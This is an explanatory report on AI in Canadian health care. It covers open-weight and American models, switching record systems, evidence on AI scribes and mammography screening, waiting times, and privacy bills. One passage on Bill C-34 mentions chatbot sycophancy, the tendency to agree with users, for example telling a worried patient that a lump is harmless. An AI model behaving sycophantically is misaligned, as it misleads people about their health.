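Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. Many other strong open-weight models also come from China or the United States, though France's Mistral publishes some.

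A lag of three to six months should hardly matter for writing notes. Alberta's scribe was still using GPT-5 in mid-2026, when that model was about ten months old. The comparison is less useful for diagnosis, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it reads a mammogram, and hospitals usually buy specialised software for that.

Running a large model is harder than downloading it. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of some of the best, takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. That won't fit in the memory of a typical AI chip, so a hospital would need a server with several chips, probably costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Smaller models can run on a single chip and may be good enough for an AI scribe. The hospital would also need staff to secure the system and test each new version, which makes more sense for a province or a large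 hospital network than for a family doctor.

### Would an American model on Canadian servers still be US-based?

Suppose an Ontario hospital runs Amazon's Ergo on its own servers. Whether the tool is "based in the United States" then depends on whether the survey respondent was thinking of the American company that makes it or the Canadian servers it runs on.

For someone worried about privacy, the tool should not count as American, because Amazon would have no data to give a US court. It should count as American if the same model ran on Amazon's servers in Montreal, because Amazon could then have data to hand over. Without that dependence on Amazon's servers, the tool would also keep working if relations between the two countries got worse, although the hospital might lose access to later versions.

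Using the model would probably still matter to someone boycotting American products, though less than a subscription would, since the hospital might pay Amazon nothing for it. Moving the servers also doesn't address concerns about quality. Amol Verma, a Toronto physician who co-founded a hospital data network, told CKOM that a model trained on US data could be biased or work badly for some racial or linguistic groups. A hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out.

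A Chinese model on the same computers would be just as private, as long as the hospital blocked the software around it from contacting outside servers. But a hospital that replaced an American model with a Chinese one because of the 68% would be guessing that its patients prefer the Chinese model, and could easily be wrong.

### The cost of switching

Record systems are the hardest layer to replace. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2017) reported that Alberta expected to spend about $1.6 billion in all on its move to Epic. The province planned to recover most of this through savings, but its auditor general questioned that plan. Changing systems can also slow care for patients. Nova Scotia Health warned that it might schedule fewer appointments at first and that visits could take longer, and Newfoundland and Labrador included slower days in its launch plan.

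Switching can also fail completely. Pennic reports that a Swedish region spent seven years preparing to adopt Oracle's system, then cancelled it after a disastrous launch. The region decided to build its own modular system instead. Canadians who want to leave American suppliers could see this as a precedent, but it will be useful only if the Swedish replacement works.

Provinces that have just installed Epic or Oracle are therefore unlikely to remove them soon, whatever patients think of American technology. A Canadian hospital would also need something better to move to. In KLAS ratings for 2025, Canadian customers gave Epic 89.3 out of 100, MEDITECH 74.2 and Oracle Health 68.9. These scores are weak evidence about which system is best, because only seven to ten organisations rated each product and Black Book Research ranked Oracle first for satisfaction the same year. But a new Canadian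 product would have to compete with at least one that its users like a lot.

A more realistic approach is to keep the American record systems and run Canadian or open-weight AI on top of them. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) suggested this when it asked whether Canada could "ring-fence" older record systems and build national AI layers. Jenkins already works this way, except that its model is American. The approach depends on the record companies continuing to let outside tools connect, and they have a reason to make that difficult because they also sell AI. Oracle introduced an AI assistant for Canadian clinicians in May 2025, and Epic announced its own note-writing tool that August. Provinces have the most power to demand open connections before they sign or renew a contract, and Nova Scotia's current contract runs until 2033.

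### Buying Canadian

People who favour Canadian procurement accept that it may cost more. Anderson Chuck of the Canadian Institute for Health Information told the conference Lowey covered that health systems under financial pressure choose big suppliers because they offer lower prices. Chuck wants Canada to pay "a little bit more" for resilience and for an industry of its own. At the same conference, Wilson argued that long, complicated tenders shut out small companies, and proposed publishing how much each hospital and province buys from Canadian-controlled firms. Publishing these figures would cost little and would show whether hospitals and provinces are following through on "buy Canadian".

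The main argument against waiting for a Canadian product is that patients lose out in the meantime. Participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's working group generally thought that investing too little in medical AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, as long as safeguards kept up. The group included people from GE HealthCare and Philips, foreign companies that sell to hospitals and could lose business under a strict preference for Canadian suppliers. The concern about delay is still reasonable, particularly if the tools shorten waits. Some members wanted Canada to follow other countries' lead, while others thought this would entrench its existing lag.

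Canada has hardly had to choose between adopting scribes quickly and buying them from Canadian suppliers. Infoway found nine Canadian companies in about three months and ran out of licences within weeks. Canada does face that choice with hospital record systems, because no Canadian supplier has a comparable product ready for a whole province. A preference for Canadian companies makes the most sense where several good ones already compete, and is hardest to justify when it would leave a hospital with an old system for another decade.

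The scribe companies now have to keep their customers without the subsidy. Clinicians had to sign up by the end of 2025 and got 12 months of funding, so the last free licences expire around the end of 2026. After that, a family doctor can pay for a Canadian scribe or switch to Heidi's free version.

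## Can AI speed up diagnosis and shorten waits?

AI can already speed up parts of diagnosis, such as reading scans and writing notes, but it is much less likely to get most Canadians to a specialist sooner. The long waits are mostly for appointments, scanners and operating rooms, and reading scans faster doesn't add more of them. In the September survey, 71% of respondents were open to AI reviewing their tests if it meant seeing a specialist sooner, though for many patients it would not shorten the wait.

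### How long Canadians wait

About six million people in Canada have no family doctor or nurse practitioner, according to a November report by the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI). *Low-income, Black and Latin American people less likely to have a family doctor* (Ireland, 2026) describes which groups the shortage affects most. Having a family doctor doesn't guarantee a quick visit, since three in four Canadians can't see theirs within a day (Global News, *3 in 4 Canadians can’t see their family doctor within a day*, 2026).

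The best-known figures on waits for specialists come from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank that surveys specialists every year. To Do Canada's *Health Care Wait Times in Canada 2026* (2026) reports that the median wait this year was 17.0 weeks from referral to seeing the specialist and another 13.7 weeks to treatment. The total of 30.7 weeks is the longest in the survey's history. Provincial totals range from 22.1 weeks in Ontario to 64.4 in New Brunswick.

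These figures probably overstate the typical wait. CIHI, which uses provincial data, found much shorter waits for scans in 2025 than the Fraser Institute did. In the table, CIHI's medians come from Doctors Manitoba's *Diagnostic waits hit new highs in Manitoba*, and the Fraser Institute's come from To Do Canada's *Health Care Wait Times in Canada 2025*.

| Scan | Fraser Institute, 2025 | CIHI, 2025 |
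|---|---|---|
| MRI | 18.1 weeks (127 days) | 59 days |
| CT | 8.8 weeks (62 days) | 15 days |

Only 13.1% of the specialists the Fraser Institute contacted in 2025 responded, and those with the longest waiting lists may have been the most eager to respond. Respondents may also have been thinking of routine patients, who wait longer. Health PEI's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Wait Times* reports that half of urgent patients in Prince Edward Island got their MRI within 9 days and half of non-urgent patients within 133. But routine patients can't explain the whole gap between the survey and official figures, because the Fraser Institute's figure for the island was 52 weeks, nearly three times the official non-urgent median.

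Patients' own reports also suggest shorter waits than the Fraser Institute reports. A Statistics Canada survey found that 36% of people seeking a first appointment with a specialist in 2024 waited three months or more (Canadian HR Reporter, *'Lost economic output'*), so most waited less. The Fraser Institute's median for that stage was 15.3 weeks in 2025, about three and a half months.

Some patients do wait as long as the higher survey estimate suggests. The median MRI wait in Manitoba was 151 days in 2025, up from 104 the year before. One in ten non-urgent patients in Prince Edward Island waited two years or more.

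### Which parts of the wait AI could shorten

A patient with a painful knee might go through six stages before an operation.

| Stage | What usually limits it | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Family doctors' time | Write notes and referral letters |
| Triage (deciding who is urgent) | Staff who read referrals | Sort referrals and flag urgent ones |
| Scan | Scanners and the technologists who run them | Shorten each scan |
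| Reading | Radiologists' time | Flag urgent scans and draft reports |
| Appointment | Specialists' time | Reduce unnecessary referrals |
| Treatment | Operating rooms, staff and beds | Little, apart from better scheduling |

Most of the excitement about AI in imaging is about reading scans, but the published waits for MRI and CT end when the patient is scanned, so faster reading can't directly reduce them. The Canadian Association of Radiologists (2026) describes a system at peak capacity, in which losing one CT scanner for a day can create a backlog of dozens of patients. There is also a shortage of staff. A radiology expert quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Imaging waits sideline nearly 2 million Canadian workers* (2026) says demand for imaging "has dramatically outpaced workforce growth".

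AI that speeds up the scan itself may therefore shorten waits more. An MRI scanner takes many measurements and turns them into a picture, and AI can build a usable picture from fewer of them. Patricia Johnson and colleagues at New York University tested this on 170 patients with knee problems in a study published in 2023. The faster scans took roughly half as long, and radiologists could diagnose from them equally well. A hospital could scan more patients in a day, though not twice as many, because patients still need time to get on and off the table.

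In emergency departments, the main cause of long waits can be something other than slow assessment. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *ED wait times on the rise across Canada* (2026) reports that one in ten patients spent more than 14 hours there, and that some of those who needed a hospital bed waited more than three times longer. CIHI traced the crowding partly to shortages of hospital beds and long-term care. *What a new report reveals about the true cause of Canada’s massive emergency wait times* (Le, 2026) explains that these causes often lie far beyond the emergency room. Even if software assessed patients faster on arrival, many would still wait for the same beds.

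### Why faster reading can leave the wait unchanged

Suppose a knee clinic gets 50 new referrals a week and sees 50 patients a week. Each patient needs a radiologist to read an MRI before joining the specialist's waiting list. One hundred patients are waiting for a reading and 600 for the specialist. At 50 patients a week, the wait is two weeks for the reading and 12 for the specialist, or 14 in all.

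The hospital then buys AI that reads scans instantly. The 100 patients who were waiting for a radiologist join the specialist's list, which grows to 700. The specialist still sees 50 a week, so the last person on the list waits 700/50 = 14 weeks, as before. This follows from Little's law, under which the average wait in a steady queue equals the number of people waiting divided by the number who leave each week.

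The wait would change if AI altered how many people needed the specialist.

| Change | Specialist's list after a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI only makes reading instant | 700 | 14 weeks |
| AI also helps doctors avoid 5 of the 50 weekly referrals | 700 − 5 × 52 = 440 | 8.8 weeks |
| AI also finds more abnormalities, adding 2.5 referrals a week | 700 + 2.5 × 52 = 830 | 16.6 weeks |

A small effect on referrals therefore matters more than a large effect on the speed of reading scans, and AI could either increase or reduce referrals. A tool that flags more harmless abnormalities would increase them and make everyone wait longer.

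AI could also reorder the waiting list. If it correctly identified five urgent patients a week and the clinic saw them within one week instead of 14, the other 45 would wait about 15.4 weeks on average. That slightly longer wait for most patients would be worthwhile if the urgent patients had cancer.

Ontario already reduces referrals without AI through a service called eConsult. A family doctor sends a specialist a written question and usually gets an answer within days. Early evaluations in Ottawa found that in about 40% of these cases, doctors avoided a referral they had been considering. AI might help by drafting the question or suggesting an answer for the specialist to check.

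At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, Devin Singh and colleagues used records of past emergency visits to train AI models that predict which common tests a child will need, so that a nurse could order them at triage before a doctor is free. They estimated in 2022 that this could streamline care in about 22% of visits. The estimate came from a simulation, not from measured waiting times. Ordering an ultrasound earlier helps only if someone is available to do it.

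### Reading mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence on AI and scans comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

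Two papers give the main results. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, compared workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due.

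| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) without AI to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% both with and without AI.

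The evidence that AI reduces interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggested. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than standard screening. AI narrowly passed that test, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

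Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier could make treatment easier. But some may never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Results from later rounds of screening would help to show how many cancers were of each kind.

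The 44% saving would not carry over to Canada, where one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. With AI, the Swedish radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman, slightly more than Canadian radiologists do without it. A Canadian programme that copied the Swedish method might find more cancers, but it probably wouldn't free much of its radiologists' time.

The Swedish trial didn't measure whether the saved time shortened anyone's wait. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a managed care journal, Jessie Gommers said that freeing radiologists for other tasks "might shorten the waiting times for patients". That seems reasonable if the radiologists use the time to clear other backlogs, but 8% more women went for further tests, which adds work later.

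A larger German study, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, had similar results for cancer detection. Among 463,094 women in the national screening programme, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it, and they didn't call back more women. The radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't adjust for. MASAI is stronger evidence because it assigned women at random, although it tested only one AI system in one part of Sweden.

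AI can save less time on other scans. In 2025, Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University reported on almost 24,000 X-ray examinations of real patients. The average time to produce a report fell from 189 seconds to 160 when AI wrote the first draft. That would save about 49 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays.

### Doctors, AI and both together

Giving doctors access to AI may not improve their diagnoses. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 50 doctors written cases based on real patients and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

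The doctors seem to have received better advice from GPT-4 than they were willing to use, though training might change that. GPT-4 also had the advantage of working from a tidy written summary. Someone had already done a large part of the diagnosis by interviewing the patient, examining them and deciding which facts to include.

Peter Brodeur and colleagues removed some of that advantage by using unedited records from real emergency patients in Boston. Using the information available at triage, OpenAI's o1 model named the right diagnosis, or something very close, in about two-thirds of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in about half. The researchers worked from past records, so the answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. o1 and GPT-4 are old models now, and current ones would probably do better.

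The most useful evidence on AI used during care comes from a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda and OpenAI tested software that checks a clinician's decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards whether or not their clinician had it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and many of Penda's clinicians are not doctors, so the benefit could be smaller in a Canadian clinic.

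None of these three studies shows that AI makes diagnosis faster. In another trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage written cases. Those with GPT-4 made better decisions but took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time would be worthwhile for a difficult case, but it would total about 50 minutes a day across 25 patients.

### How much time AI scribes save

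Canada's Drug Agency's *2025 Watch List* (2025) reports that clinicians in Ontario who used AI scribes spent an average of three fewer hours per week on administrative tasks. In laboratory settings the reduction was 69.5%, which shows how much of a tool's benefit can be lost when it is used in a real clinic.

A randomised trial reported in 2025 found smaller savings. Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to none for two months, and measured their time from computer logs. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other cut it by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. For a five-minute note, a 9.5% cut saves less than half a minute, or about ten minutes over a day with 20 patients. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular users may have saved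 more.

Canada Health Infoway's free scribes have supported more than 11.5 million patient visits. An independent evaluation, which the C.D. Howe Institute summarises, found that about 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable and about 80% reported a significant drop in mental load. Roughly three-quarters said they saved time. Of those, about half spent the time on other administrative or clinical tasks, and about a fifth used it to see or take on more patients.

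Only about 15% of clinicians (a fifth of three-quarters) used the time they saved for more patient care of a kind that could shorten waits. At that rate, 1,500 of the 10,000 clinicians in the programme would do so. If each of them has 1,200 patients, works 40 hours a week and saves the full three hours, each could take on 7.5% more patients, or 90, for a total of 135,000. That is about 2% of the six million people who have no family doctor or nurse practitioner. If all 10,000 clinicians did the same, the total would be 900,000, or 15%.

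Scribes may still be worth buying, because a doctor who finishes work on time may be less likely to retire early. Keeping one doctor with 1,200 patients provides care for about as many people as persuading 13 others to take on 90 each. The evaluation results the institute gives do not show whether scribes reduce early retirement. But a government that pays for scribes mainly to shorten waits should ask clinics to report how many new patients they accept.

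### What Ontario's auditor found

Before Supply Ontario approved 20 AI scribe companies, it gave them all the same two recordings of simulated medical visits, and clinicians checked the notes their software produced. Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) that every company's notes contained at least one kind of error.

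| Error | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information, such as a referral to therapy nobody had mentioned | 9 |

These products could pass because the scoring rules gave accuracy 4% of the points and a company's presence in Ontario 30%. A company could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. Supply Ontario also relied on companies' own claims about whether they keep data in Canada, which 80% of the survey's respondents wanted, so even the preference for local suppliers did little to verify it.

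The audit used only two recordings, far too few to show how often scribes make mistakes in practice. The companies produced the notes on their own premises, so a dishonest company could have picked its best attempt, and the real products may have been worse. The products may also have improved since. According to the institute's summary, the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

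Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute also calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that human review and "procurement discipline" are in place, but the audit had just found that procurement discipline was missing.

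A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit should notice a wrong drug, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked each note, and the auditor recommended that it should. Confirmation would make it clear who is responsible for the note, though tired doctors can click a button without reading the note. Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it could require this in future purchases. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight in its scoring, but will set minimum scores for them.

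### Relying too much on AI

Experiments on scans suggest that human review may not catch most errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real AI is wrong much less often than these suggestions were, but that could make doctors even less watchful.

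Doctors may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. They reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that had to stop using an American tool at short notice could be left with doctors who are less skilled than before they had it.

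### Patients for whom AI works less well

In MASAI, the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, which is reassuring because dense tissue can hide tumours. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the software works equally well across Canada's racial and ethnic groups.

Other systems have been less accurate for some groups of patients. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in Toronto trained models on large collections of chest X-rays, most of them American, and reported in 2021 that the models were more likely to wrongly label Black, Hispanic and female patients as healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first, the sick patients it missed would wait longest.

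Scribes can have a similar problem with speech. Ontario's auditor warned that they might misunderstand people with different accents. The auditor also found that Supply Ontario had asked companies to describe how they prevent bias, but hadn't asked for test results. Supply Ontario has agreed to require test results in future. Hospitals could run a basic test themselves by having people with a range of local accents read the same script and comparing the scribe's notes.

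## What are governments doing about regulation, data and funding?

The federal government has proposed stricter privacy rules for companies and promised $400 million for AI in health care, but Parliament had not passed any of the relevant bills by late November 2026. Even if it passes all of them, companies will still be able to send health data abroad and train AI on some of it there.

| What respondents wanted | What exists | What the federal government has proposed |
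|---|---|---|
| More federal regulation of how AI companies use health data (86%) | A privacy law from 2000 with weak enforcement | A new regulator with large penalties |
| Health data that stay in Canada and don't train AI abroad (80%) | No national requirement | A risk assessment before data leave, but no ban |
| Government funding of AI for drugs, devices and running the health system (over 80%) | Free AI scribes for 10,000 clinicians, and research grants | $400 million for projects and data |

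### Who regulates what

No single regulator approves AI for use in Canadian health care. The law firm MLT Aikins notes in its guide, *Artificial intelligence in Canadian health care*, that Canada has no comprehensive AI law, so hospitals and clinics have to rely on privacy laws, professional standards and other existing rules.

| Regulator | What it oversees | Software that reads scans | AI scribe |
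|---|---|---|---|
| Health Canada, the federal health department | Safety and effectiveness of medical devices | Usually needs a licence | Usually needs none if it only writes notes |
| Provinces and their privacy commissioners | Health records | The hospital must protect the scan | The clinic must protect the recording and the note |
| Professional colleges, which license and discipline clinicians | Clinicians' conduct | The doctor answers for the diagnosis | The doctor answers for the note |

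Health Canada sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Companies need a licence for each product in the upper three classes, and have to submit more evidence for riskier products. In February 2025 the department published guidance for devices that use machine learning. The department expects companies to describe the data they trained the software on, show how well it works for different groups of patients, and monitor the software after it goes on sale. Companies can also get planned updates approved in advance, so they don't have to apply again every time they retrain the model.

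A device licence covers safety and effectiveness, and an American company can get one on the same terms as a Canadian company. Licensing can therefore help patients who fear a wrong diagnosis, but it does very little to reassure the 68% who are uncomfortable with US-based tools.

Health Canada generally doesn't treat software as a medical device if it only keeps records or handles administration, so an AI scribe that just drafts notes probably falls outside the medical device rules. One that suggests a diagnosis or a drug might need a licence, depending on what the company says the product is for and whether the doctor can check the basis for the suggestion. This distinction is awkward because a scribe that records the wrong drug, as 12 of the 20 products in Ontario's audit did, can harm a patient even if it makes no suggestions.

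Health Canada's powers over medical devices also mostly apply only when someone sells the device. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built software called CHARTWatch that warns staff when a patient is likely to get much worse, and a 2024 evaluation linked it to 26% fewer unexpected deaths. A hospital that builds such a tool and uses it only on its own wards generally doesn't need a licence. So a tool made by a Canadian hospital can get less federal scrutiny than one the hospital buys from the United States, even though people who distrust American companies would presumably prefer the Canadian one.

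### The failure of Bill C-27

The government tried to pass a general AI law in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes C-27's three parts: a new privacy law for companies, a tribunal to enforce it, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI part would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. In late 2023 the minister proposed counting AI in health care as high-impact, except for uses already under the medical device rules. This proposal could have covered many AI scribes.

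The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session and all its unfinished bills. *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken, attributes the earlier bill's slow progress partly to its combination of privacy reform with a widely criticised AI law.

The government has not brought the AI law back, but introduced two narrower bills instead in June 2026. Bill C-34, on digital safety, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told Ridder that Ottawa needs to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Sycophancy could be dangerous for someone who hopes to hear that a lump is harmless.

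### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June, bears most directly on companies' use of health data. For example, a Toronto company might want to send what users type into its symptom-checking app to a server in Virginia to train an AI model.

Under PIPEDA, the current federal privacy law, the company generally needs users' consent and has to protect their data when a contractor handles it abroad. If the company breaks the rules, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but can't fine it or order it to stop.

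Bill C-36 would add several obligations.

1. The company would have to treat the symptoms as sensitive, because the bill names health information as a sensitive category.
2. It would still need consent unless an exception applied. One exception covers a company's "legitimate interest", and the company would have to complete a privacy assessment before using it. Its purpose would also have to be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.
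3. Before sending anything to Virginia, it would have to assess the privacy risks and take steps to reduce them, for example through a contract with whoever runs the server.
4. If it broke the law, the regulator could issue a binding order and a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty would be $300 million. The Government of Canada (2026) also lists fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for the most serious offences.

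Users would also get new rights over automated decisions. For example, if a private insurer's software rejected a drug claim, the patient could ask for an explanation and put their case to an employee able to review the decision.

The company could avoid most of this by anonymizing the data, because Bill C-36 doesn't apply to anonymized information. Bill C-27 would have required that nobody could identify a person from the data by any means. Bill C-36 requires only that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identification, though the change to the data must still be permanent. A company could probably meet this standard with a table of blood pressure readings. Meeting it would be much harder with users' own descriptions of their illness, job and family. Once the data met the standard, the company could send them anywhere and train any model on them.

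The bill therefore falls short of both things the 80% asked for. A company that completes the assessment of foreign transfers can still send the data, and a contract can't stop a US court from ordering disclosure, although the government presents the assessment as a protection for Canada's digital sovereignty. The assessment would protect data better if the regulator insisted on encryption with keys held in Canada wherever practical. This may still be possible, because the bill leaves many details of foreign transfers to regulations. However, the bill also requires the regulator to consider trade obligations and the importance of innovation and economic growth.

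### What Ottawa can't easily reach

Bill C-36 would apply to personal information that organisations handle "in the course of commercial activities", as Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains. A public hospital treating patients is generally not engaged in commercial activity, so provincial law governs its records. The bill would therefore affect symptom-checking apps more than hospitals' choice of AI, but the survey's question about US-based tools was about the health system.

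When a company works for a hospital, provincial health privacy law usually controls what it can do with patients' records, but federal law may also apply, particularly if the company moves data across a border. Bill C-27 would have made a supplier fully subject to the federal rules if it used data for its own purposes. Fasken notes that Bill C-36 keeps most of the earlier bill's structure, including its approach to suppliers, so an AI scribe company that trained its own model on a clinic's transcripts without permission could well face federal penalties.

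Provinces can act without waiting for the federal government. Ontario passed a law in 2024 that lets it set rules for AI in public bodies, including hospitals, but its effect depends on the regulations the province makes. Provinces also decide what their health agencies buy, which gives them a quicker way to restrict US-based tools than any of the federal bills.

### Why the new privacy rules could take until 2030

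Geist (2026), the law professor who co-wrote the commentary on protecting health data, expects Bill C-36 to bring no substantive change before 2030, mainly because its privacy rules can't take effect until a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, is in place. Parliament has to create the commission through Bill C-34, and the government then has to appoint its members and set it up.

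The government wants one body to oversee both privacy and online safety because the two overlap, for instance when a website checks a child's age. Critics include David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, who considers it unnecessarily risky to take oversight of companies away from the existing Privacy Commissioner. The new commission may also be less independent, because the cabinet would appoint its members and it would report through a minister, whereas the Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament.

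The critics have the better argument on timing. Parliament could give the existing commissioner the power to issue orders and penalties, and the commissioner's staff already investigate privacy complaints. Companies are adopting medical AI now, and by 2030 many hospitals will have signed contracts under the old rules.

The government seems committed to its plan. In September, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, affirmed that Canada would have a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). According to a post by Geist, Bill C-34 had three days of debate in the House of Commons this autumn before committee hearings. Bill C-36 was behind Bill C-34, and the Commons had not begun its second-reading debate, the first full debate on a bill, when it rose for the summer (Parliament of Canada, 2026, *An Act to enact the Protecting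 Privacy and Consumer Data Act*).

### The Connected Care for Canadians Act

Bill S-5, the Connected Care for Canadians Act, is mainly meant to make health data easier to share. It would require companies that sell health software to follow common standards so that their systems can exchange records, and ban "data blocking", which is when a company prevents or obstructs that exchange. MyParliament, a website that explains bills, gives the example of an emergency department that can't easily see a patient's blood test because a private lab's software blocks data sharing.

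Only 29% of health care providers share patients' information electronically and securely outside their own practice, according to *Federal government introduces Connected Care for Canadians Act to boost healthcare system* (So, 2026).

The bill could reduce Canada's dependence on American companies because its ban on data blocking would make it harder for Epic, MEDITECH and Oracle to favour their own AI. Most large hospitals are unlikely to replace those companies' systems soon, so a Canadian AI company has to connect its product to one of them. But the same rules would help American AI companies connect theirs. The bill is not designed to limit where data go or who trains AI on them, so it would do little for the 86% who want tighter rules on how companies use health data.

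The government first introduced the act in June 2024, and that version died in the same prorogation as Bill C-27. Parliament of Canada's *Connected Care for Canadians Act* (2026) shows that the new version passed the Senate on 26 May 2026 and reached the Commons two days later. According to Moir and Esmail's *New Law Won't Fix Canada's Health Records* (2026), it was still at second reading on 24 November.

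Moir and Esmail of the Fraser Institute doubt that Bill S-5 will achieve much. They describe its content as "rather bare bones", with the details left to regulations, and note that Canada Health Infoway has spent more than $2.5 billion since 2001 without solving the problem. Infoway's poor record is weaker evidence about the bill than they suggest, because Infoway could pay for better systems but couldn't force software companies to connect them. The bill would create that obligation.

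First Nations are concerned instead about who controls the records once they can move. In a March debate transcribed in the Senate of Canada's *Connected Care for Canadians Bill* (2026), a senator read out a call for the bill to define First Nation data sovereignty. The call referred to OCAP, a set of principles under which First Nations own, control, access and possess data about their people. For many First Nations, moving data from an American server to a government server in Ottawa would not meet those principles.

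### The money in AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It names five priority sectors, starting with health and life sciences. Santis Health lists three commitments for health.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Missions Program | $200 million | Targeted projects to improve Canadians' health |
| Health Sector Data Space, with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) | $100 million | Link standardised data for clinical trials, research and measuring how well the system performs |
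| VITAL | $100 million | Expand a network of hospital data |

The total of $400 million is about $10 per Canadian. Nova Scotia, with about a million people, is paying Oracle almost as much for a single record system. The strategy can fund research and trials of new tools, but not their adoption by hospitals across the country.

Federal funding could still give the government some influence over how companies use health data. The government could require every project it funds to keep identifiable records in Canada and forbid partners from reusing them for other AI models. These conditions would apply only to funded projects, but the government could impose them years before Bill C-36 takes effect.

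### How VITAL works

VITAL is a project to let researchers study data from hospitals in several provinces without putting all the records in one place. Amol Verma and Fahad Razak, physicians at St. Michael's Hospital, founded it. The first phase connects 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec, which serve over 20 million people. According to Unity Health Toronto's *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael’s Hospital physicians*, each province keeps its own hospitals' data, with names and other identifying details removed, and VITAL connects the provincial collections so that researchers can analyse them together.

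The general technique is called federated analysis. For example, to find out how many patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, die in hospital, a researcher sends the same short program to each province. Each province runs it on its own data and returns two numbers.

| Province | Patients with sepsis (invented) | Deaths (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 2,000 | 400 |
| Alberta | 1,000 | 150 |
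| Quebec | 1,000 | 200 |
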